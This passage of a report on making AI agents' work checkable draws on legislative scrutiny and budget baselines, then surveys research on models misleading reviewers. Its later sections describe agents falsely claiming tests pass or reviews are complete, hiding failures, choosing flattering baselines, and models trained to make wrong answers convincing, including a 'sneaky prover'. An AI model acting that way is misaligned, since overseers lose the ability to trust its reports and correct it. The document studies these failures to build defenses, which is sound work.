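According to *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), it is still an open question which kinds of attached evidence improve the review of AI-written changes. Nobody has compared reviewers with and without the three kinds below, so the argument for them is based on the failures described above.

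An agent should put unrelated changes in separate pull requests. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* found that 39.9% of a sample of merged Claude Code pull requests had more than one purpose, compared with 12.2% of people's. One project closed an oversized pull request in favour of smaller ones that would be easier to review. But the most common combination was a new feature with its tests, and those belong together. A better division is between changes meant to alter the program's behaviour and changes meant only to tidy the code. If a pull request is described as a tidy-up, any difference in behaviour is a reason to reject it.

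Splitting by size alone could hide a change's risk, because an agent could divide it into ten pieces that each look harmless. Each pull request should therefore link to the others in its series and state their combined effect.

**A test that fails before the change and passes after it.** A passing test may have nothing to do with the change. Running it on both the old and new code gives the reviewer more information:

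| Old code | New code | What the reviewer learns about this input |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | The change had the intended effect |
| Passes | Passes | The tested behaviour stayed the same |
| Passes | Fails | The change broke something |
| Fails | Fails | The problem remains |

The project's server should run the tests on both versions of the code, so that the reviewer doesn't have to rely on the agent's report. It should also show why the old code failed, because any test of a completely new function fails on code where that function doesn't exist. In the refund task, the two useless tests would have gone from fail to pass even though the agent's code ignored refunds.

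Mutation testing tools can check the tests for new code by adding mistakes to the code and seeing whether any test fails. If a tool deletes the line that subtracts refunds and every test still passes, the tests don't check that subtraction. The agent should also list the requirements that have no test.

Counting tests, or asking a model whether they look adequate, doesn't reliably show whether they are. *VeeReview* (Dautovi and Wu, 2026) used a language model and a set of rules to judge whether pull requests contained evidence that matched the change. Across 1,454 matched pairs, agents appeared to leave out such evidence less often than people did. But the researchers concluded that a model's judgements partly reflect how a pull request is presented. They also could not establish the right answers, because two people who labelled 25 pull requests agreed only slightly more often than chance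 would predict (κ = 0.154, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

**Behaviour that should stay the same.** The tool-hire fix already had a test that failed before and passed after, and it would still have charged late fees to punctual customers. What it lacked was a test of something that was not supposed to change. If the agent had listed "no fee for an invoice paid on its due date" and tested it, the result would have gone from pass to fail. The agent could then have left `days_between` alone and added the extra day only when calculating the price of a hire. Its pull request might include this:

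```
Should change:     hire from 1 to 3 May      2 days -> 3 days
Should not change: invoice paid on due date  no fee -> no fee
                   invoice paid a day late   fee    -> fee
Not tested:        hires returned early
Run by:            project server, on old and new code
```

An agent can list only the behaviour it thought of, and one that overlooked the invoices when writing the code will probably leave them out of the list too. Software can help by searching the project for every place that uses the changed function. For the original one-line fix, that search would have returned `invoices/late_fees.py`, giving the reviewer a reason to open it.

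## Bills that amend existing law: marked-up text and cost baselines

A bill that changes existing law gives instructions for editing another text, like a code diff without the old file, so a legislator who has only the bill can't tell what the law will say afterwards. *Keeling Schedules and Clarity in Amending Legislation* (Cormacain, 2013) gives the example of a bill that replaces "5" with "7" in section 1(2) of an imaginary Theft Act. A reader has to look up the Act to learn that the numbers are years in prison.

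Real laws are harder to follow because many have changed several times. Cormacain, who drafts legislation, once worked on an article of Northern Ireland's police law. To find out what the article said, a reader without help would have had to compare the original 1984 order with five later ones.

A drafter can instead replace the whole section, as guidelines for European Union law recommend. The reader then sees the new law in full but has to search for what changed. An agent that rewrites an entire file to change one line creates the same problem. Marked-up law shows the old text with deletions and additions, so the reader can see both the change and the result.

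### A definition that changes other sections

Suppose a bill contains this instruction about an invented law:

```
In section 2 of the Workplace Act 2010, for "10" substitute "50".
```

Marked up, section 2 looks like this:

```
  In this Act, "small employer" means an employer with
- fewer than 10 employees.
+ fewer than 50 employees.
```

A legislator can now see that more firms will count as small, but not what follows from being small. For a firm with 30 employees, the bill changes at least three other rules:

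| Rule (wording unchanged) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Section 7: all except small employers must give five days' paid sick leave | Five days | None |
| Section 12: inspectors must give small employers 14 days' notice | No notice | 14 days |
| Fire Drills Act: exempts small employers, as the Workplace Act defines them | Yearly drill | No drill |

Neither the bill nor the marked-up section mentions sick leave. The tool-hire fix caused late fees in the same way, and a similar search would help here. Software can list every section that uses the defined term, and a statistics office can estimate how many firms have 10 to 49 employees. The search will miss a law that relies on the definition without using the term, for example by exempting "any employer to whom section 7 does not apply".

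Some amendments leave the old text untouched. Cormacain describes a 2001 Act that renamed a government department in Northern Ireland and required the old name in any earlier law to be read as the new one. This is easy to draft, but someone reading an earlier law can't tell from its text that the name has changed. The United Kingdom's Civil Partnership Act 2004 mostly edited each law directly instead, for instance by adding "or civil partner" after "spouse", and its schedules fill nearly 300 pages.

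Direct edits can also miss text that needs changing. A government drafter gave an example in the House of Lords Constitution Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2025). In April 2022 one Act renamed the NHS Commissioning Board as NHS England, and within seconds another Act became law with the old name still in it. The mistake was harmless because any court would have understood the reference. But someone checking either bill alone could easily have found nothing wrong.

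### The Ramseyer and Cordon rules

Since 1929, the Ramseyer rule has required US House committees to show how a bill they send to the House would change existing statutes. The committee's report must mark the deletions and additions, for example in struck-through and italic type. The Cordon rule requires much the same of Senate committees.

Both rules are easy to avoid. The Ramseyer rule doesn't apply to a bill that reaches the House without a committee report. According to Hobnob Blog's *From the Congressional Glossary*, a member who wants to enforce the rule must object when the House calls up the bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deschler's Precedents* records that the Speaker may then overrule the objection because the committee has "substantially complied". For major bills, the House usually votes beforehand to waive all such objections at once. A Senate committee can skip the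 comparison by stating in its report that doing so is necessary to speed up the Senate's business.

A comparison can also show the wrong version of a bill. In 1961 the House required committee reports on amended bills to show the effect of the amended version. But party leaders may change the text again after the report. A newer House rule, reproduced in Budget Counsel's *Clause 12 of Rule XXI*, therefore calls for an electronic comparison with current law for bills on the floor. If the text differs from the committee's, the House must also publish a comparison of the two. The House can waive this rule as well.

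### How well software applies amendments

Committee experts used to spend weeks on a large bill, applying thousands of amendments to hundreds of statutes by hand. In October 2022 the House released the Comparative Print Suite, which automates much of this work. *Executing United States Bills into Law* (Mador-Haim and Hershowitz, 2023) describes how it works.

The software looks for phrases such as "is amended" and translates each amendment into a command. It then fetches the relevant law as it stood on the bill's date and runs the command on it. If a bill strikes "President" from a section where the word occurs three times, but doesn't say "each place it appears", the software reports a possible mistake, because drafters normally include that phrase when they mean all three.

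Mador-Haim and Hershowitz ran it on the bills of the Congress that sat from 2021 to 2023:

| Result | Amendments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Applied to the law | 134,254 | 69.2% |
| Couldn't find the law | 23,976 | 12.3% |
| Law's text didn't match the amendment | 21,905 | 11.3% |
| Couldn't interpret the wording | 10,670 | 5.5% |
| Other | 3,346 | 1.7% |

They emphasise that the software could interpret 94.5% of the amendments. The 69.2% it could apply is more relevant to a reviewer, because nearly a third of the changes would be missing from the marked-up law until someone fixed the problem. The software reports its failures, and a mismatch may reveal a typing error in the bill. But neither figure measures how many of the applied amendments were correct, which would require a comparison with versions made by hand. The count may also leave out provisions that override a law without a phrase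 like "is amended".

These figures may be out of date. The Office of the Clerk's *Comparative Print Suite* (2026) mentions improvements to the language processing but gives no new accuracy rates. All House staff can now compare two versions of a bill, but only those who complete an online course, a little over 400 so far, can use the tool that compares a bill with current law. A pilot has extended it to about 70 staff in Senate offices.

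House Rules Committee Democrats' *Comparative Print*, which compares two sets of committee rules, carries a notice that a computer generated it, that nobody has reviewed it for accuracy, and that readers should not treat it as authoritative. Agents' proposals could carry a similarly honest notice.

### Keeling schedules

In the United Kingdom, marked-up law is called a Keeling schedule, after the member of Parliament who proposed it in the 1930s. It reproduces the older Act as the bill would change it, in the bill or in a separate document. No general rule requires one. In Hansard (1970), the official record of debates, the Prime Minister says that attaching one to every bill would be neither practicable nor useful.

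The House of Lords Constitution Committee praised the schedules in 2004. Fifteen years later, in UK Parliament's *The Legislative Process*, the committee said it was disappointed that the government still did not produce them routinely and recommended them for every bill that substantially amends earlier law. One witness thought they mattered less now that online services show how legislation will read once amended.

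Departments publish some schedules voluntarily, but not always in time. The House of Commons was due to hold its first debate on a data protection bill on 17 April 2023, according to Bird & Bird's *UK DP Reform Redlines (Keeling Schedules)*. The law firm had prepared its own marked-up versions by then, but the government didn't publish the official ones until 10 May, according to RPC's *Keeling Schedules published for the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill* (2023).

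A schedule also goes out of date when Parliament amends the bill. The government's schedules for its 2023 *Criminal Justice Bill* show how the first version of the bill would have changed the law. But when the government proposed amendments to a procurement bill on 27 June 2022, it published a marked-up text the next day, according to a list kept by the UK Parliament.

### The provision on state AI laws

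On 22 May 2025 the US House passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a package of tax and spending changes more than a thousand pages long, by 215 votes to 214. A provision on pages 278 and 279 of the House version barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI. On 3 June Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill, wrote on X that she had not known about this provision and would have voted no if she had. Her no vote would have defeated the bill that day. The Senate later removed the provision by 99 votes to 1.

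Greene's account is plausible, although nobody can confirm what she knew and politicians have an obvious reason to disown an unpopular provision. Anyone who reached page 278 could read the provision, and the responsible committee had published it more than a week before the vote, but there was too much else to read.

Marked-up law would not have helped her, because the provision did not amend any existing statute, and the laws it would have blocked were state laws, which a comparison with federal law leaves out. A short index of new powers and prohibitions would have been more useful, with an entry such as "States may not enforce most AI laws for ten years, pages 278–279". Someone other than the bill's sponsors should compile the index, because sponsors could leave out whatever they expected members to oppose.

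Splitting the package into separate bills would also have made the provision easier to notice. The House of Lords Constitution Committee's *Legislative standards of the Constitution Committee* (2025) advises against omnibus bills because they hinder scrutiny. But each separate bill has to go through every stage. The US Congress had a further reason to combine everything. The bill used reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget bills by a simple majority, when most other major bills effectively need 60 of 100 votes. Congress can use reconciliation only a few times a year at most.

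### Did the act add $3.3 trillion or save $0.5 trillion?

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), a nonpartisan agency that analyses bills for Congress, produced two official cost estimates for the same bill. Both included tax figures from another congressional body.

Many of the tax cuts that Congress passed in 2017 were due to expire at the end of 2025, and the new bill made most of them permanent. A current-law baseline assumes that the cuts would have expired on schedule, while a current-policy baseline assumes that they would have continued. On 28 June, the Congressional Budget Office (2025) estimated that the bill would reduce deficits by $507.6 billion over ten years relative to the current-policy baseline. A day later, Bloomberg Government's *Tax Bill Would Add $3.3 Trillion to US Deficits, CBO Says* (2025) reported the estimate relative to the current-law baseline.

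| Ten-year effect on deficits | Against current law | Against current policy |
|---|---|---|
| Tax and health title, Senate text of 27 June | Adds nearly $3.5 trillion | Cuts $0.3 trillion |
| Whole bill, Senate text of 27 June | Adds nearly $3.3 trillion | Cuts $0.5 trillion |
| Act as signed on 4 July | Adds just under $3.4 trillion | Cuts $0.4 trillion |

The first row comes from the Congressional Budget Office's letter *Estimated Budgetary Effects of Title VII, Finance* (2025), and the last from the Washington Examiner's *CBO says ‘big, beautiful bill’ will add $3.4 trillion to deficits* (2025).

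Let *D* be the total deficit over ten years if the bill passes, and let *B* be the total under the baseline. The reported effect is *D* − *B*, so the gap between the two estimates for the whole bill is

(*D* − *B*_law) − (*D* − *B*_policy) = *B*_policy − *B*_law ≈ $3.8 trillion

*D* cancels out, so the estimates do not differ on what would happen under the bill. The $3.8 trillion is the cost of extending the 2017 tax cuts, and American Action Forum's *Unpacking the Senate's Updated Budget Resolution* gives the same figure. Both baselines rested on the same facts about the present, whereas Terraform's plan from an empty state file started from an incorrect record of what existed.

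### The case for each baseline

Lindsey Graham, the Republican chairman of the Senate Budget Committee, chose current policy as the baseline. In the committee's *Chairman Graham*, he cites section 312 of the Congressional Budget Act, which he says lets him determine the baseline. That authority does not explain why he chose current policy.

Republicans' main argument was that keeping tax rates where they are is not a tax cut, because a family would pay the same in 2026 as in 2025. They also pointed out that the law requires the CBO to assume in its usual baseline that many large spending programmes will continue after they expire, but that most temporary tax cuts will end.

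The Associated Press (2025) reported that opponents called this "magic math". The tax cuts Congress passed in 2017 had expiry dates, which kept their official cost down because the estimate left out most of the cost of later years. If renewing the cuts is then scored as costing nothing, no official estimate ever includes most of that later cost.

Graham also applied the current-policy principle selectively. His baseline extended 26 provisions of the 2017 act but not the enhanced health insurance subsidies, which were due to expire at the same time. The new act also has temporary provisions, and making ten of them permanent would add $858 billion to deficits, according to American Action Forum's *CBO Estimates the Fiscal Impact of the One Big Beautiful Bill*. If a future chairman chooses a current-policy baseline again, renewing these provisions could also count as costing nothing.

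The current-law figure is more useful to someone deciding how to vote, because the choice is between passing the bill and leaving the law alone, and under the law as it stood taxes would have risen. It also counts the cost of a temporary measure when Congress renews it. Current policy may well be the better forecast, though, since few people expected Congress to let all the tax cuts lapse.

The baseline also affected what the Senate could pass. The Byrd rule forbids reconciliation bills from increasing deficits beyond the period the budget covers, which here meant after 2034. According to the CBO's letter, the tax and health title would increase those later deficits relative to current law but not relative to Graham's baseline. Under a current-law baseline, Republicans would probably have had to let the tax cuts expire again or save enough money elsewhere. The Hill reported that the presiding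 senator said the chair had to rely on the Budget Committee's determinations, so the Senate judged the bill against a baseline set by Graham, who supported it.

### Fixing the baseline before the proposal

An agent can also make new spending look like a saving through its choice of baseline. Suppose a company rents 20 servers for $5,000 a month on a trial that ends on 31 December, and the agent proposes to keep 18 of them for all of next year at $4,500 a month. The agent can truthfully write that this saves $6,000 compared with current spending. But if nobody acts, the trial will end and the company will pay nothing, so the proposal adds $54,000.

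An agent that chooses its own baseline can often find one that flatters its proposal. It may do so without intending to mislead, because current spending is the figure it has. The company should therefore decide in advance what its agents must compare their proposals with. Waypoint's list of rejected alternatives doesn't solve this, since the agent writes that list too.

The CBO's usual baseline follows rules in laws from 1974 and 1985, so nobody designed it to make the 2025 bill look cheap or expensive. But a fixed baseline goes out of date. The American Action Forum notes that the January 2025 version did not reflect later decisions on tariffs and immigration or later changes in the economy. A company can update its baselines on a schedule, as long as the agent doesn't control the timing.

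The baseline should also record when anything temporary expires. Otherwise, an agent could ask for a one-week permission and, a week later, describe making it permanent as "no change". If the baseline includes the expiry date, the second proposal will show up as a new permission.

A fair objection is that no baseline is neutral. A current-law baseline includes expiry dates that legislators sometimes chose to make a bill look cheaper. A current-policy baseline requires someone to decide which policies count. Even a "do nothing" baseline requires a prediction, because a manager who refuses to renew the servers may have to rent others in February.

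A proposal can show several baselines. The CBO published both estimates within two days, and anyone who read both could work out that the difference was the cost of extending the old tax cuts. The two estimates together are more informative than either alone. Two or three baselines are probably enough, since a longer list would make it easy for each reader to pick a favourite.

Showing several does not settle which one to use for a rule with a pass mark, such as the Byrd rule or a company's spending limit. Someone has to choose that one beforehand. The server proposal might then look like this:

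```
Cost next year:              $54,000
If nobody acts:              $0         adds $54,000
If spending stays the same:  $60,000    saves $6,000

Baseline for spending limit: if nobody acts
Set by:                      finance department, in March
Limit without a manager:     $10,000
```

The agent can still argue that the servers are worth the money, but a manager will have to approve them. If the proposal had been measured against current spending, it would have counted as a saving and gone through without a manager's approval.

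## Training models to be checkable, or to win approval

An agent may compare its proposal with a flattering baseline because its training rewarded proposals that people approved, not because it is trying to mislead anyone. Developers train many language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model called the reward model learns to predict those ratings, and developers then adjust the first model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings.

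Suppose a model answers a share *p* of questions correctly, and reviewers approve a share *a* of its correct answers and a share *b* of its wrong ones. Its overall approval rate is

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

Training can raise this number by making more answers correct, which raises *p*, or by making wrong answers more convincing, which raises *b*. For an agent's proposals, *b* is the unsafe approval rate. We can't tell from the ratings which of the two happened, because a reviewer who accepts a wrong answer rates it the same as a right one. If a task is too hard for the model to improve at, training can raise the number only by making wrong answers more convincing.

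Training strengthens whatever behavior scored well, so a model can learn to mislead reviewers without any intent to deceive. If reviewers approve more deletions when the proposal leaves out how many rows would be deleted, a model trained on their decisions will tend to leave that number out.

### Wrong answers that survive a timed check

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In their reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Evaluators then had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and could consult the story. In the programming task, evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem, and could run it on their own tests. The 35 reading evaluators were experienced readers from a freelance site, and the ten programming evaluators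 were engineering and computer science students. All earned more for correct judgements.

The researchers used two reward models to train the reading model, one based on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on the general preferences of chatbot users. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed a problem's two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

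| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training | Change in overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| Reading, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 points |

The models barely improved at the tasks, but the share of their wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points on reading with the first reward model and by 18.3 points on programming. Evaluators accepted more wrong programs even though they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

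Before training, a wrong program usually failed the first test an evaluator wrote. Afterwards, wrong programs could pass all of an evaluator's three to five tests while failing most of the tests in the problem's full set. They were also harder to read, with fewer small named functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators had to rely on their tests. They contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. The reading model learned to invent more believable evidence and to stop contradicting itself halfway through an argument.

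When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models misled people far less often when they were wrong. The researchers also tried to detect bad behaviour from a model's internal activity. This method worked well on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' own model. Looking for signs of a deliberate trick may therefore miss errors that ordinary training has made persuasive.

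### The missing stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this work but ended up disputing it in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the training software had cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens (word fragments), although the average story has about 5,000. By their estimate, 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable from what remained. The reward model received none of the story. In the formula, *p* could hardly rise and the reward model couldn't recognise a correct answer, so the model being trained had little to learn except persuasion. In their rerun, that model picked the same letter about 98% of the time.

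Chandna and colleagues then supplied the full stories, used a newer model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned almost nothing, although its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The missing stories therefore explain much of the failure to learn, but the older model or the lack of reasoning must also have contributed to the original pattern.

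They reran only the version with general preferences and did not repeat the human evaluation. In the programming task, they found that the software had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense code. But they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result.

In a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, the original authors reply that many companies also cut long inputs, and that real reviewers don't have time to check an answer against a long document. The second point applies to many agent proposals. But the paper presented its training as standard practice without mentioning either limit. So the reading result is better evidence about rewards assigned without access to the facts than about RLHF in general. The programming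 result still stands, although nobody has published a full replication of it.

The critics accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on users' reactions. In a well-known case, OpenAI's GPT-4o pleased its users too much after an April 2025 update. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that when a user claimed to feel like a god and a prophet, the model called this "incredibly powerful".

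### A helpful prover and a sneaky one

If training can make errors more convincing, it might also make a reviewer better at catching them. In Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, OpenAI researchers tried to train both a model that writes solutions and a model that checks them. Legibility here means how easily a reader can check a solution. Both models came from the GPT-4 family. The larger one, the prover, writes solutions to school maths problems, and the smaller one, the verifier, scores how likely each solution is to be correct. The verifier's initial training used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's. The researchers knew the right answer to every problem.

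The training runs in rounds:

1. The prover writes many solutions, some of them wrong.
2. The verifier learns to give correct solutions higher scores than wrong ones.
3. The prover trains in two roles, with a different prompt for each. The helpful prover tries to write correct solutions that the verifier will accept, and the sneaky prover tries to write wrong ones that it will accept.
4. The researchers add solutions from both roles to the verifier's training examples and start the next round, with both models reset to their original versions.

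Let *V′* be the verifier's score for a solution, minus its average score for the prover's attempts at the same problem in the same role. The reward is then:

| Solution | Helpful prover | Sneaky prover |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, scored above average | *V′* | −*V′* |
| Wrong, scored above average | −*V′* | *V′* |
| Scored at or below average | −1 | −1 |

The goal is completeness and soundness. Completeness means the helpful prover writes correct solutions and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means the verifier rejects every wrong solution that a prover of the same kind could write. This is a demanding version of checkability, because the verifier must tell right solutions from wrong ones even when a prover writes the wrong ones to look right. In practice, the researchers could only approximate it.

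OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) gives the example of a word problem in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover wrote that 5 × 9 is 36, an error anyone with a calculator could catch. By the third round, it multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three and concluded that the father was 75. All its multiplications were correct, but it had misread the question.

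The sneaky prover needed more and more training to find wrong solutions that fooled the verifier. But a verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool from round to round, and one that was 10,000 times smaller made training unstable.

### What people could check, and what it cost

The researchers then gave 75 people 45 seconds to judge each solution and collected almost 16,000 judgements. A prover trained only to get the right answer came to write long and eventually almost unintelligible solutions, and people made nearly twice as many errors on these as on solutions from a less heavily trained prover. When the prover was trained with the verifier, people judged its solutions faster and more accurately from round to round. By the end, they judged the helpful prover's solutions about as well as those of the original model, which had learned from human-written maths. The training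 kept solutions legible while the prover improved, even though no human had rated their clarity.

The helpful prover solved about 60% of the problems, compared with about 80% for the prover trained for correctness alone. OpenAI describes this as keeping half of the improvement. The researchers call the loss of accuracy a "legibility tax".

The method depends on the sneaky prover because its solutions train the verifier to recognize persuasive mistakes. Without it, the verifier would encounter only the mistakes a prover makes by accident. But the same training produces a model that is good at getting wrong solutions past a reviewer. The helpful and sneaky provers are the same model, and an extra paragraph in the prompt switches it between roles.

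People may also find the sneaky prover's errors harder to spot as training goes on. In a pilot study, participants judged its solutions less accurately in later rounds. This is weak evidence, because only ten people took part and they saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness could have changed their results. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed.

They also tried rewarding the prover for the verifier's score alone, which is close to ordinary RLHF. In the early rounds, the prover found ways to score well with wrong answers, until fewer than 20% of its answers were correct. The known answers are therefore essential, and a developer who wanted to train agents this way would have to know what each proposed action does. The sandbox that Wu, Chen and colleagues built to try out commands could provide some of that information. A sneaky agent could then write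 proposals that conceal a deletion, and a reviewing model could learn to catch them, but it would learn only about harms that someone had thought to measure.

### Separating the answer from the explanation

The accuracy cost may be avoidable. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) divided the prover's job between two models, as the OpenAI researchers had suggested. A solver is trained only to find the right answer. A translator then rewrites the solution so that the verifier can check it, but must keep the solver's answer.

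On school maths problems, the solver got 57.0% right, and 56.9% of the translated solutions were correct. A single prover trained roughly as OpenAI did got 22.3%. That gap is larger than the one OpenAI found, possibly because the single prover could not reason before writing its proof. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could be another main cause of the legibility tax.

Keeping the solver's answer creates a new risk. The solver is wrong 43% of the time, and a skilled translator could make those wrong answers look well supported. Training therefore penalises the translator when it writes an unusually convincing proof of a wrong answer. The penalty again requires knowing the right answers during training, and afterwards it helps only if proofs of wrong answers look worse than proofs of right ones.

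A translated solution also does not have to describe how the solver reached its answer. In maths, this does not matter if the proof is valid. For an agent, a separate explanation could be enough to show that a filter matches 40 records, but not to show why the agent chose to delete them.

The follow-up reproduced the loss of accuracy and found a way to avoid it, but it used small models from 2023 and 2024 and had no human evaluators. The finding that solutions become easier for people to check therefore still rests on OpenAI's study of school maths, and neither study tested agents.

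### Plans, logs and final messages

Agents already write accounts of their own work, and researchers can compare these with logs of what the agents did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examines 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. Claude Code accounted for 83% of the sessions. The paper compares the plans an agent stated, its final message to the developer, and the log of 355,942 tool calls. The log is a trusted record because the software surrounding the agent wrote it.

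On average, the final message referred to about one action in eleven. Much of the omission is ordinary summarising, since a typical session had 59 actions and a typical message made four claims. But leaving out more actions was only a weak sign of trouble, since the share left out was only about 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

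To compare the three records, the researchers reduced each step to one of six types, such as reading, writing or running a command. Let *P* be the plan, *L* the log and *R* the final message, and let |*P*| be the number of steps in *P*. *LCS*(*A*, *B*) is the length of the longest series of steps that appears in both *A* and *B* in the same order. Then

*divergence* = 1 − *LCS*(*P*, *L*) / |*P*|

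*drift* = [*LCS*(*R*, *P*) − *LCS*(*R*, *L*)] / |*R*|

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but completes only the first two steps. Its divergence is 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33. If its final message claims an edit and a test run, both claims match the plan but only one matches the log, so the drift is (2 − 1) / 2 = 0.5. Positive drift means the message matches the plan more closely than the log.

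Drift was positive in 38.7% of the 2,327 sessions that had all three records, and the median was zero. Drift rose with divergence (correlation 0.55). Median drift was negative when agents had followed their plans exactly. In the group that had departed furthest from their plans, messages tended to resemble the plan more than the log.

Part of this pattern follows from the definitions. Drift can be positive only if the agent departs from the plan, because when an agent carries out every planned step in order, any series of steps that the message shares with the plan is also in the log. Some of the rise would appear even if agents wrote their messages without regard to the plan. Repeating the calculation with messages from unrelated sessions would show how much of it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked that the lengths of the three records did not explain the result, and they draw no conclusion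 about intent.

### Linking an outcome to its test

About a third of the claims in the final messages concerned outcomes, such as "All tests pass." In one session, the agent made that claim although it had only searched the test files, not run them. The drift measure might not detect this, because it counts both searching files and running tests as running a command.

A claim about an action can point to the action itself. If the agent writes that it edited a file, the log contains the edit. But the edit doesn't prove that the bug is gone, so a claim that the agent fixed the bug has to point to whatever verified the fix. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest marking every outcome claim that has no such action in the log. With invented details, the result might look like this:

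```
Claim:        all tests pass
Last edit:    14:12
Verified by:  full test run at 14:20, 212 passed, 0 failed

Claim:        the backup can be restored
Verified by:  nothing in the log
```

The times matter because a test run before the last edit doesn't check the final code. A proposal to delete a database could easily include the second claim, and a reviewer might approve the deletion because of it.

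It is unclear how many outcome claims lack support. The researchers asked a language model to judge this, but it agreed too rarely with a person who checked the same claims (κ = 0.185). The person found support for only 36 of 99 claims, but the 99 were drawn from those that simple matching rules could not settle, so the share is weak evidence about claims in general.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) instead started from cases where a user challenged an agent's claim and the agent then admitted that the claim was wrong or unsupported. Of 339 such claims, 69.3% overstated the success of the task. One agent reported that it had repaired a database's setup, but its code discarded every instruction for creating the tables. These cases can't show how often agents overstate their success, because they include only claims that a user doubted. Agents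 may also sometimes admit a mistake just because the user insists.

### Reviews that skip files

In a controlled test, current agents often gave false or incomplete accounts of what they had reviewed. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on five review tasks, such as checking a billing service for security problems. The models had access to all the files, which were short enough for them to read. The researchers planted between one and four defects in each set of files and asked the agents to state what they had reviewed. They counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one line that appeared only in that file.

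| What happened | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Skipped files and said so | 152 | 76.8% |
| Skipped files without mentioning it | 213 | 42.0% |
| Skipped files but claimed a complete review | 409 | 58.2% |

Agents skipped at least one file in 67.9% of runs, and in 80.4% of those they either claimed a complete review or did not mention the skipped files. The agents that admitted skipping files missed the most defects, but a developer reading their accounts would know to look further.

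These rates may not apply to everyday work. Smyth and colleagues used large, demanding collections of files because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also don't say whether the behaviour was intentional. An agent could lose track of which files it had opened and then write the kind of summary that usually follows a review.

They suspect that training rewards work that looks finished, much as in Wen and colleagues' experiment, but they did not test this. OpenAI has blamed earlier false claims by its o3 model on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. It responded by giving models impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still misled the reader in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

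Another possible cause is that training tasks were easy enough that models finished everything they reported finishing. Training would then never have distinguished doing the work from saying it was done. Either way, Smyth and colleagues recommend that graders compare an agent's account with a trustworthy record of its actions.

### Whether agents hide consequences from an approver

The drifting messages and skipped files are omissions and false claims that can occur without intent. Wen and colleagues' models and the sneaky prover both learned to persuade through training, but the researchers intended that result only for the sneaky prover. Deliberate concealment also requires that the agent had the information and left it out to avoid a refusal or gain a reward.

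*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on tasks they could not complete as asked, for example because a tool was broken or a file was missing. Agents built on 11 models typically hid the failure by guessing results, switching to another source or making up a file. Changing the prompt to discourage this helped only a little.

For *DecepEval*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) also varied the motive. They wrote 1,532 tasks in two versions with the same facts and tools. One version was neutral, while the other added a pressure, a reward, an opportunity to escape checking or a conflict between goals. They counted an agent as deceptive if it misrepresented facts that it had been given. The averages for nine recent models were:

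| Task | Deceptive, neutral version | Deceptive, with inducement |
|---|---|---|
| Using tools and reporting the results | 9.8% | 51.3% |
| Coding | 9.7% | 37.3% |
| Long projects with changing facts | 31.3% | 87.0% |

Good behaviour in the neutral version did not reliably predict good behaviour in the version with inducements. In the long projects, Grok 4.5's rate of misbehaviour rose from 3% in the neutral version to almost 100% with inducements. Xu and colleagues suggest that coding had the lowest rate with inducements because tests can expose a false claim.

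Since only the inducement changed, it explains most of the increase. This is fairly strong evidence of deliberate concealment in the limited sense above. However, some inducements come close to an order to mislead. In one task, a department requires the agent to keep an assessment's original conclusion without reopening the review, although the evidence now contradicts that conclusion. An agent that complies may be following instructions more than pursuing a goal of its own. When the researchers combined four inducements, Claude Opus 5 deceived less often (19.3%) than with one (58.7%) and refused more often, perhaps because the manipulation had become obvious.

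Most of this evidence concerns what agents write about work they have already done. One task in *DecepEval* is closer to a proposal, because an assistant has to prepare an application even though required data on the project's outcomes are missing. Making up the data would mislead whoever decides on the application. But the scenario is scripted, and the published rates do not separate requests for approval from false reports.

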